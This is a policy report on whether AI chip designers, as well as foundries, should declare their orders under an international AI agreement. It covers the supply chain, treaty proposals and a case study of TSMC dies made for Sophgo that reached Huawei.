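# Should AI chip designers declare their orders as well as the factories that build the chips?

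## How an AI chip is designed, ordered and built

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix multiplications used to train and run AI models. It is easy to tell apart from the processor in a phone. Notes to a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, list two distinguishing features: specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and mounted right next to the processor.

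People who want an international agreement on AI tend to focus on these chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives four reasons: frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, that power is measurable, states can restrict it in a way they cannot restrict data or algorithms, and few companies make the hardware. An agreement that limits or tracks chips requires knowing how many exist and who ordered them, and that information is spread across several companies.

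The company whose name is on an AI chip usually did not make it. In this market, Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom are fabless designers, which means they design chips and pay others to manufacture them. A foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufactures chips that other companies have designed. Nvidia lists its suppliers in the *Business* section of its annual report for the year to January 2026. TSMC and Samsung produce the wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell Nvidia the memory. Hon Hai (which trades as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. An order for AI chips is therefore several orders to different firms, and the designer is the only party that deals with most of them.

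### From the first drawing to the loading dock

Work on an AI chip begins years before anyone buys a wafer. The designer's architects write a specification that sets how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory it will address and how it will communicate with neighbouring chips. In the next stage, physical design, engineers turn the chip's logical description into a layout that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. They need the foundry's process design kit, a confidential set of rules for what a given manufacturing process can print, so the foundry usually knows who its customer is long before the first order. Some designers hire a design-service firm for this stage, and that firm often places and manages the foundry order too, under contracts that vary a good deal.

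Tape-out is when the designer releases the finished layout to the foundry. The tape-out file is very important for a declaration because it is normally the foundry's first record tying a specific chip to a specific customer. The foundry checks the layout against its rules and has a set of photomasks made. These are patterned plates through which its machines project each layer of the circuit onto silicon. A mask set for a leading-edge process costs millions of dollars and can print only one design. The foundry then makes trial wafers. If the trial chips have faults, the designer corrects the layout and tapes out again.

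Once the design works, the designer sends a purchase order for volume production. The order states the product, quantity, price and delivery dates, and it becomes a contract when the foundry acknowledges it. The quantity is commonly given in wafers, the silicon discs that the factory processes, rather than in finished chips. The foundry then processes the wafers in numbered lots over several months, and its software logs every step of each lot.

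A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. Each copy is a die. The foundry or a test contractor probes the dies while they are still on the wafer, marks the bad ones on a map, and a saw then cuts the wafer apart. The share of dies that work well enough to use is the yield, and it makes the step from wafers to chips surprisingly loose. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter *d*, with a die area *A*, is

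πd²/4A − πd/√(2A).

The second term accounts for the partial dies lost around the edge. For a standard 300 mm wafer and a large AI die of 800 mm², the formula gives about 64 whole dies per wafer. If a designer orders 10,000 wafers, they will contain about 380,000 good dies at a yield of 60 percent and about 510,000 at 80 percent. If each accelerator uses two dies, the order is enough for between 190,000 and 255,000 accelerators. These yields are illustrative, as companies keep their actual yields confidential.

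The processor dies then go through advanced packaging, which joins them to high-bandwidth memory. In TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a slice of silicon full of fine wiring, and this assembly goes onto a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC does this kind of work itself, as do outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL). A test house then runs the finished chips at operating speed, sorts the good ones into grades and rejects the rest. Contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers, which go to the customer.

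| Step | Who acts | Main record | Usual owner of the goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture and physical design | Designer, sometimes with a design-service firm | Specification, layout file | No goods yet; the designer owns the design |
| Tape-out | Designer sends, foundry receives | Tape-out form, mask order | The customer usually pays for the masks; the foundry keeps them |
| Purchase order | Designer or an intermediary | Order and acknowledgement | No goods yet |
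| Wafer processing | Foundry | Lot history | Foundry |
| Probing and dicing | Foundry or OSAT | Wafer map | Designer, if the foundry has already sold it the wafers |
| Advanced packaging | Foundry or OSAT | Work order, bill of materials | Designer, for dies and memory it supplies; otherwise the foundry |
| Final test | OSAT or foundry | Test log | As in packaging |
| Assembly and shipment | Contract manufacturer, designer | Packing list, invoice, export papers | Passes to the buyer at the point the sales contract names |

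The last column is the least certain because contracts determine when ownership passes, and companies rarely publish them. A foundry that also does the packaging may own everything until it sells the designer the complete package. An OSAT often holds dies and memory that belong to other companies. Nvidia buys some materials itself, including memory and substrates, and leaves most raw materials to its suppliers, so one accelerator can contain parts with different owners when the packaging company assembles it. A declaration of "chips held" or "chips received" is easier to check than one of "chips owned", which would depend on these contract terms.

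### Forecasts, allocations, purchase orders and deliveries

Even a simple request, "declare your orders", has at least four possible meanings, and the numbers can be far apart.

A forecast is the designer's non-binding estimate of what it will need. The designer shares it with suppliers so that they can plan, and revises it as often as it likes. Nvidia (2026), in its report for the quarter to 26 July, warns investors that its demand estimates "can be inaccurate", and a government that received the same estimates should expect them to be no more accurate.

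With a reserved allocation, a supplier sets aside part of its future output for one customer, who often pays up front. At a foundry, this is called a wafer allocation. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's July agreement with Amkor includes a prepayment towards new packaging and test capacity in the United States. *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (Trend, 2026) gives further examples from November. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, and SPIL is adding packaging lines for Nvidia that should be ready by mid-2029. From an allocation like SPIL's, one can tell the customer and the rough volume of work years ahead, but not which chip it is for, since the chips packaged on those lines in 2029 may not have reached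 tape-out yet.

A purchase order is a binding commitment to buy a stated quantity of a stated product. In practice, orders can be hard to distinguish from allocations. Nvidia lets suppliers buy inventory according to criteria it sets, and it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements, possibly at a cost, until it places firm orders. At other times it has placed non-cancellable orders well ahead of normal lead times. Declaration rules would have to specify which of these arrangements count as orders, because otherwise two honest companies could report the same arrangement differently.

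Delivery is the handover of goods. It is the only one of the four that an inspector could count in a warehouse, but it happens several times along the chain, as wafers go to the packaging company, packages to the board maker, and servers to the buyer, who may not be the final user. Nvidia calls server makers, distributors and others that buy from it "direct customers", and those that buy through them "indirect customers". It has to estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. In the July quarter, direct customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, but the company cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. A designer's delivery figures are therefore good evidence of what it delivered, but weaker evidence of where the chips ended up.

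Purchase commitments can differ greatly from deliveries, as they did for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the chip there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, and licences granted that August led to only about $60 million of sales. Anyone adding up purchase orders in early 2025 would have counted H20s that never reached a Chinese data centre. Some of those chips had still been built and were held as inventory, which an agreement on chip stocks would need to count.

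The forward-looking records also change fast. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments stood at $279 billion in late July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. By 25 October they had reached $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The annual breakdown is more striking than the total:

| Due in fiscal year | As of 26 July 2026 | As of 25 October 2026 |
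| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |

Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months, so an honest declaration in July would have been badly out of date by October. Dollar amounts are also hard to convert into chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, which might reflect more accelerators, more memory in each one, higher prices, or some mix of these. A declaration would need to give the number of units ordered, because a dollar figure would be close to useless for counting processors.

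### How few companies are involved

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres, up 110 percent on the year before. These figures show the scale of the largest designer but not its market share, partly because Google and Amazon install many of their own chips in their own data centres and don't record those as chip sales. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It attribute "the vast majority" of AI chip designs to Nvidia, without giving a number or a date.

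The UN Scientific Advisory Board attributes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips to TSMC, and the treaty notes contain a similar figure for the most advanced logic chips. Neither figure is a 2026 measurement, so "90 percent" is better read as "nearly all" than as a current statistic. Nvidia still depends on TSMC for its newest platform, Vera Rubin, which began volume shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The platform uses TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes and its CoWoS packaging, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). The treaty notes describe most AI chips as products of the 5-nanometre family, which perhaps two or three plants can make. That description looks dated, and the move to 3 nanometres will change which plants a monitor has to watch.

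The memory is nearly as concentrated, with two or three companies dominating supply. TSMC's central position in advanced packaging is weakening as Nvidia spends heavily to bring in other companies. Nvidia's two 2026 agreements with Amkor, for plants in Arizona and South Korea, total nearly $3 billion, and its funding for SPIL runs to billions more, according to Trend. The same round of deals is meant to double chip-testing capacity between 2026 and 2027. A reporting system could therefore cover the wafers for most of the world's AI chips with one company's cooperation, but it would need a larger and growing number of companies to cover packaging and testing.

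### What a declaration is

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a party of what it holds, makes or transfers, in an agreed format and by an agreed date. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new member thirty days to declare its stockpiles and production sites. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, each side sent the other updated counts of its missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year. In an inspection, outsiders visit a site and look for themselves, and a declaration gives them a claim to test. Without inspections or another independent source of data, a declaration is only as reliable as whoever signed it. It still has some force, because a false entry is itself a violation and leaves a written record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board takes a similar view of AI, saying that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight but could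 be one of the first steps while more sophisticated methods, such as verification hardware on the chips, are still years away.

An agreement on chips would have to choose its declarants, the companies or states that must report. The factories are an obvious place to start because a few companies do most of the manufacturing. Under a manufacturer-only declaration, only foundries and packaging plants would report. A two-sided declaration would also require the customer to report the same order separately. That would mean more paperwork, more commercially sensitive data in government hands, and a second set of numbers that may disagree with the first for innocent reasons. What would the customer's report add to the factory's?

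## What factories can report on their own and what they cannot see

Whether chip designers should also declare their orders depends on how much the factories could report without help. Current proposals for AI agreements assume that the factories could report a great deal. These proposals focus on the factories and on the data centres that use the chips, and include little about the designers in between.

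### What the proposals ask of chip makers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban very large AI training runs and keep almost all AI chips in monitored data centres.

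Under Article VI of the draft, monitoring starts with the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. It then covers every sale and transfer until the buyer installs the finished chips in a declared data centre. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the work. If a plant can't be monitored, it has to stop making AI chips until it can be. The coalition's Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China as members, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to future annexes.

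*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tools that could do this. Companies at key points in the supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier and keep chain-of-custody records, which document each time they store a component or pass it on. Inspectors would visit the fabrication plants, audit inventories and interview employees to check that each plant has its declared manufacturing capacity and that nobody there is making or shipping chips without authorisation.

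*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind declarations. A government can easily prove that it has something but will struggle to prove that it doesn't. Verification therefore tends to start from a list of declared sites, objects and activities, and verifiers search separately for anything the list omits. Computing power is also finite, so the more of it a country can account for, the less remains for anything forbidden. This accounting would miss the output of a secret chip plant, although money and skilled staff that go into known production aren't available for a hidden plant.

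None of these mechanisms requires a chip designer to declare its orders. A designer such as Nvidia would come under Article VI when it sold chips, and Article VIII of the same draft would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues would also look for chips already in circulation by collecting several years of sales records from "manufacturers", which they take to include Nvidia and AMD, although neither makes its own chips. Those records would show who bought chips in the past, but not what the designers have on order now. The chain of custody that Scher and Thiergart describe could cover a designer that takes delivery of dies. They also suggest that governments may need to evaluate each other's chip designs, but the purpose would be to confirm that the chips contain agreed security features. Harack and colleagues make a general argument for declarations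 that doesn't depend on which company signs them.

### The case for asking only the factories

There are good reasons to leave designers out. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, whereas anyone with enough money and engineers can start a design company. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which this report calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule gave the reporting duty to "front-end fabricators", its term for foundries, because only a few of them can make the chips in question and they can help check the much larger number of designers and packaging companies they work with.

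The rule's first lists of trusted companies name 33 chip designers and 24 packaging and test companies, which gives a rough idea of how many firms are involved. Some of the designers, such as Boeing and Nokia, are not known for AI accelerators, so the number of relevant large firms is below 33. But the list also leaves out start-ups that the government had not yet vetted, which are the companies a regulator knows least about.

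Factories are also easier to inspect. An inspector can compare a factory's paperwork with its masks, wafers and machines, whereas a designer's office mostly contains files, which a dishonest company can rewrite. Governments also have more leverage over factories, because closing one stops its chip production, while a banned design company can reappear under another name.

I think the best argument for a manufacturer-only declaration is arithmetic.

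 The draft treaty would have each country register its large groups of AI chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until the Coalition Technical Body certified their destruction. Inspectors could then check whether

chips made = chips installed + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed.

If the right-hand side came up short, some chips would be missing, and this would be clear without asking the designer. The equation is only approximate, because the draft lets people keep small groups of chips, equivalent to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100 accelerators, outside the monitored sites. More seriously, it counts only chips that somebody has identified as AI chips. If a foundry records an AI die as a networking chip and the buyer hides it, the die is missing from both sides and the figures still balance.

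Another weakness of relying only on manufacturers is that most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which would find it hard to sign a treaty alongside China because of its political status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That might well work, but a manufacturer-only system would then get most of its data through one special arrangement. Many of the largest designers are American companies, so their declarations would reach the coalition by a different route.

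The US rule is also a weaker precedent for manufacturer-only reporting than it appears, because the foundry files the report but some of the information in it comes from designers, who have to agree to supply it.

### What a foundry can check for itself

US export controls apply to chips above certain performance levels, so a foundry has to determine whether a customer's chip exceeds them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that its earlier guidance had not ensured that foundries could do this.

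A foundry can report some facts fairly reliably. It knows immediately which process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 5-nanometre) it is using, and it can find out how many transistors the finished product has by asking the packaging company.

Performance is much harder. A common measure, which the draft treaty also uses, is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

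MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of these combined operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. An expert might be able to work out from the layout how many multiplying circuits a chip has. But the chip's speed also depends on its clock rate, and the designer can change the clock rate or switch off some of the circuits after the foundry has finished the wafer.

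The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise found that performance is hard to judge from a design file. Contracts may also bar some foundries from analysing a customer's confidential files, though the bureau gave no figure for how common such contracts are. An international agreement could override them, but the files would still be hard to interpret.

A foundry can describe each die accurately and still not know what product it will be packaged into. Since 2023, US guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. It also described a customer that orders a die just under that threshold and hires another company to package it into something more powerful. For example, two dies of 49 billion transistors each would raise no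 suspicion separately, but a package containing both would have 98 billion.

These are an agency's arguments for its own rule, and it gives few numbers. But they fit how the industry works, and people who commented on the earlier rules had often asked for help with this problem. Together with the treaty proposals, the arguments point to five gaps in what a factory can report.

### Gap 1: Whom the order is really for

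A foundry knows which company signed the contract, sent the layout and paid, but that company may be a design-service firm acting for a client, or a front. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that Chinese and other entities had persistently tried to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In one well-known case, dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned up in Huawei processors.

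Inspecting the factory would not close this gap. An inspector would find a genuine contract, a genuine payment and wafers that match both. The inspector might also find hints that foundries are supposed to look for under the US rule, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer that pays too much. Proof would have to come from the customer's side, such as its ownership records, funding and contract with whoever commissioned the design.

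### Gap 2: What the die is for

The draft treaty defines "advanced" chips by process node, which a foundry can confirm immediately. It defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which depends on the designer's purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. Large high-bandwidth memory is one of the two features that identify today's AI chips, but it is added only at the packaging stage, after the wafer has left the foundry.

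Inspectors could close much of this gap if they were allowed to open layout files, examine sample dies under a microscope and run the finished chips. Restrictions on new designs, like those in Article VIII, would also help, because inspectors could compare each wafer with a short catalogue of known chips. Designers would object to outsiders reading their most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues argue that such conflicts can disappear if a check reveals only the fact in question, but opening a layout file reveals far more.

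Even a perfect inspection would show only what a die can do. The same die can go into a graphics card for games or an accelerator for a data centre, and the foundry may not know how many of each the designer plans to sell.

### Gap 3: Where dies go after they leave

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for monitoring factories. It let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left former missile plants. Dies are much easier to hide than missiles. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, each 300 mm across, which together contain about 1,600 dies of 800 mm². At a yield of 60 percent, about 960 of those dies would work. If each provided about as much computing power as an H100, one carrier would hold 60 times the computing power that the draft treaty allows in a single unmonitored group.

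Cameras and audits at the foundry could confirm that the dies left for the declared packaging plant. Confirming that they arrived requires counting them there, and then again at the companies that build the boards and servers. Article VI covers those sites too. Even without the designer's help, monitoring every plant in the chain could close most of the gap left by inspecting only the foundry. But the coalition would first have to know which plants to monitor, and the designer could provide a list.

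Neither factory reports nor designer declarations would catch a buyer who resells finished chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That tenfold range shows how hard it is to track chips after a sale.

### Gap 4: One design split among several plants

A designer can split its production between foundries, and an accelerator can combine several kinds of die from different factories. The designer's total output may therefore be unclear even if each factory's report is correct.

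Suppose two foundries each report 120,000 dies for the same customer, whose accelerator contains two computing dies. If both foundries make the computing die, the customer has enough for 120,000 accelerators. If one makes computing dies and the other makes communication dies, also used in pairs, the customer has enough for only 60,000. The customer would exceed a limit of 100,000 accelerators a year only in the first case.

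When two foundries make dies for the same product, an inspector at one could not tell what the other was making. A central office with both reports could work it out if the foundries described the dies properly and used the same customer name and product code. Comparing the layouts would be less reliable, because each foundry has its own design rules and engineers have to redraw a chip to move it between them. The packaging company sees the dies together and could settle the count, but only for the share of the work it receives, and later than the designer, who has the full parts list from the start.

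### Gap 5: What is ordered but not yet made

A count of finished chips does not measure future production, which matters if an agreement limits annual output. If a foundry starts 10,000 AI wafers a month and each takes four months to finish, it has 40,000 wafers in progress. With 64 dies per wafer and a yield of 60 percent, those wafers contain about 1.5 million good dies. An office that counted only finished chips could discover that the foundry had reached its limit when another 1.5 million good dies were already in production. The US rule has a similar delay because foundries report their sales after each quarter ends.

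Inspectors at the foundry could count the unfinished wafers and estimate the most its machines could produce. Scher and Thiergart include capacity among the things they would have inspectors check. Orders that the foundry has accepted but not started exist only in its books. Inspectors with access to those books could count these orders too, but only for that foundry.

A foundry's reports would still not show what a customer had ordered elsewhere, or whether it had bought enough memory and packaging to turn the wafers into accelerators. A large wafer order with no matching memory might mean that the customer expects to cancel or that it is making a different kind of chip, and the foundry's order book would look the same in both cases.

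## How chips ordered by Sophgo ended up in Huawei processors

A foundry can record every wafer correctly and still list the wrong customer, as TSMC seems to have done in 2023 and 2024. It made millions of AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the dies apparently went to Huawei. The orders and the wafers were real, so the case is a good test of whether a second declaration, from Sophgo, would have helped.

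### From the 2020 cut-off to the unpaid penalty

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics. Companies on the list can't receive American goods or technology without a licence. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so they fall under US export controls. The United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei in 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September of that year.

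*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a 7-nanometre AI accelerator that Huawei had planned to make at TSMC in 2020. The new US restrictions disrupted that plan by cutting off production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and its Kirin chips. Further US controls in 2022 and 2023 were meant to keep all Chinese designers of advanced AI chips out of TSMC's leading factories.

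Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time. It is an affiliate of Bitmain, which sells Bitcoin-mining equipment, according to The Edge Malaysia. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, which obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024. Moolenaar was arguing for stricter enforcement, and he took his figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, so his letter does not independently confirm them.

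In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. Two unnamed people later told Reuters that it matched a die TSMC had made for Sophgo, in a report republished by Claims Journal (2025). The US government had not found the diversion through its own controls. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says the company told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI.

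The Bureau of Industry and Security added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, at the same time as it issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, its main response to the case. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, many of them Sophgo units. Sophgo Technologies alone has four aliases, and one Chengdu company appears as Suanfeng in the notice's explanation and Suanze in its list. An office that matched orders by customer name would first have to work out that these companies are related.

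In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Moolenaar values the wafers at roughly $500 million, so $1 billion would be about the legal maximum. The Commerce Department has settled for much less before. In 2023 Seagate, a disk drive maker, paid $300 million over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion.

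The department normally starts such a case with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond, but it had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025. Sixteen months later, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". Neither his letter nor Alper's Reuters report on it mentions a settlement. The Commerce Department and TSMC did not respond to her request for comment.

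### Why the counts run from two to three million

TSMC has not published the number of dies it made for Sophgo, so the available figures come from outsiders. CSIS relied on government officials for its figure, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, gave Reuters an estimate, and SemiAnalysis has published another. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses two different figures in one 2025 article.

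| Source | Number of dies | What the number covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Ascend 910B dies that TSMC made, all of them now with Huawei |
| Heim, in Claims Journal | Nearly 3 million | Chips that TSMC made to a design matching Sophgo's and that "likely" reached Huawei |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 2.9 million | Ascend dies that Huawei received |
| IFP, first figure | More than 3 million | Dies that TSMC made for Chinese firms' AI work, only some of them illegally |
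| IFP, second figure | More than 2 million | Dies that Huawei bought through shell companies |

The highest number, IFP's "over three million", is probably not a separate estimate, because its source is the Reuters report, in which Heim said *nearly* three million. IFP's lower number is the CSIS figure, which it cites. The remaining estimates range from about 2 million to 2.9 million.

Even the figures of "more than 2 million" and 2.9 million dies may not conflict, because the first is a minimum. The officials may have known about only some of the shipments, or one count may include faulty dies that the other leaves out. If about 69 percent of the dies worked, 2.9 million dies would include 2 million working ones. That is only a guess, as neither source explains its figure this way.

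The $500 million figure doesn't show which count is right either. If the wafers cost that much, each die cost about $172 on the higher count of 2.9 million and $250 on the lower count of 2 million. Determining the right count would require the price TSMC charged per wafer and the number of good dies on each. The difference matters because the Ascend 910C, Huawei's more advanced processor, uses two of these dies, so the higher count is enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs and the lower count for at most 1 million.

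A declaration from the manufacturer alone would have settled most of this. TSMC knows how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo, and a regulator with that number would not need to estimate it from teardowns and the accounts of unnamed officials. But TSMC could not have named the real customer.

### What nobody has shown about the route to Huawei

Sophgo said in an October 2024 statement that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It also said that the Commerce Department's investigation was unrelated to the company, according to Data Center Dynamics.

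There is strong physical evidence that a Huawei processor contained a TSMC die. The public evidence linking that die to Sophgo is weaker, because it rests mainly on unnamed people who said the designs matched. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew more than it published, but in its notice it wrote only that the 16 companies it listed "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", without giving quantities or dates. It gave the same reasons for listing all 16 and didn't distinguish between their roles, though several, including PowerAir in Singapore and Quliang Electronics in Fujian, don't have Sophgo in their names.

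The public record therefore does not show whether Huawei commissioned the design from the start or obtained the dies later, who paid Sophgo, or how many companies handled the dies on the way. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, while CSIS refers to "shell companies" and Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From* (2025) refers to "intermediaries". Sophgo may have sold the dies to a third company without knowing that the buyer was acting for Huawei. That would fit both the denial and the die that TechInsights found, though it would be odd for a designer to sell millions of bare dies without asking what they were for.

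A duty to declare its sales would have led investigators to the next buyer if Sophgo was an honest company that someone else deceived. But if Sophgo was a front, it would have lied in its declarations wherever it thought it could get away with it.

### What if Sophgo had also declared its orders?

Suppose an agreement had required both companies to report, and Sophgo had ordered 50,000 wafers (a number chosen for illustration). TSMC would have declared that it shipped 50,000 wafers to Sophgo, and Sophgo would have declared that it ordered and received 50,000 wafers from TSMC. The declarations would have matched without either company lying, because both described the same real wafers. A regulator who compared the figures would probably have become more confident that nothing was wrong.

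An order declaration stops at the point where the diversion starts. To catch it, a regulator would have to ask what happened next:

dies received = dies in products sold + dies in stock + dies scrapped.

Based on published estimates, Sophgo would have had to account for between 2 million and 2.9 million dies. It could have reported some of them as scrap, but even if it had claimed that half were faulty, it would still have had to explain at least a million.

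If Sophgo had been required to declare how many finished products it sold, it could have admitted that it sold no accelerators containing this die, which would have raised the question of why it kept ordering more. Otherwise it would have had to invent customers for a million or more accelerators. People in the industry would have noticed real sales on that scale, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024. Invented sales are also easy to check if buyers have to register their chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require.

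This test has two weaknesses. It is slow, because a designer with a new chip can plausibly report no sales for a year or more, and by then Huawei would have received many of the dies. It also relies on Sophgo's own description of the product. If Sophgo had described the die as part of a device that the agreement doesn't track, its buyers would have had nothing to register.

Counting the dies in stock would have worked less well than one might expect, though it looks like the simplest check because an inspector can go to a warehouse and do it. Huawei kept most of the dies in what SemiAnalysis calls a "die bank" instead of using them immediately. Even if nearly half of Huawei's 2024 processors were 910Cs, and all of them used TSMC's dies, they would have needed only about 760,000. By SemiAnalysis's count, that would have left Huawei with about 2.1 million loose dies at the end of the year,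 ignoring any that it had used earlier or ruined in packaging.

If Sophgo had warning of an inspection, Huawei could have lent it those dies for the day. They would have filled about 1,300 carriers, or a few truckloads, assuming 1,600 dies per carrier, the figure for large AI dies. Any lot numbers would have matched TSMC's records because the dies were genuine. The inspector would have found only the dies already inside processors missing, and Sophgo could have blamed some of that shortage on scrap. A surprise inspection would have been much riskier for Sophgo.

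If Sophgo had named the plant that would package its dies, an inspector could have checked whether they arrived and what left the building. The inspector would quickly have discovered a false answer, because the plant would have had no dies to show. If the answer was true, the inspector would have found either a plant making Huawei processors or a store of dies that nobody was packaging.

Declaring memory purchases would also have been useful. CSIS reports that Huawei stockpiled more than a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory. If Sophgo had ordered millions of AI dies without buying any memory for them, a regulator could have asked why before any processors reached the market. No published source covers whether Sophgo bought memory.

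But the packaging plant has to be honest or open to inspection. CSIS reports that TSMC's dies went to China, where US officials can't inspect factories at will. An international agreement that included China could give inspectors that access. But under such an agreement the plants would probably be reporting already, and the designer's declaration would mainly help inspectors find the right plant.

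**Comparison with Huawei's earlier chips.** Of the four checks, only this one could have stopped the diversion before volume production, and it doesn't depend on Sophgo telling the truth. TSMC worked on Huawei's AI chips until 2020. If it still had their layouts, it could have compared Sophgo's design with them at tape-out. Engineers reuse large blocks of circuitry from one generation to the next, so a design closely related to one of Huawei's Ascend chips might have stood out. But nobody has published such a comparison, and it's unclear how much the Sophgo die had in common with Huawei's older designs. The check would also have missed a new designer with no earlier chips at the same foundry.

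The die was for AI applications and the customer had its headquarters in China. Heim argues that this should have been enough for TSMC to stop the order, even without recognising the design as Huawei's. TSMC says its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. They can both be right, because Heim is talking about the design TSMC received and TSMC is talking about what happened to the dies afterwards. But if Heim is right, the main failure was that TSMC did not act on information it already had, and a second set of order figures would not have fixed that.

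Of the four, comparing designs was the most likely to prevent the diversion, and the packaging destination was the most likely to expose it early. Sales figures were the most useful information that only Sophgo could have declared, because to falsify them it would have had to invent a large number of customers.

### Which gaps would have stayed open

If Sophgo had declared only its orders, the first three gaps in factory reporting would have remained. Sophgo would have named itself as the customer, so the regulator would not have learned whom the order was really for. A wafer count does not show what a die is for, and an order record does not show where the dies go after they leave the foundry.

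The declaration would have helped a little with the fifth gap, orders that the foundry has not yet filled. Sophgo could have reported how many wafers it still expected, and a regulator could have used that number to judge how large the problem might become. But TSMC had the same number in its order book, so Sophgo's report would have been useful mainly as a check on TSMC.

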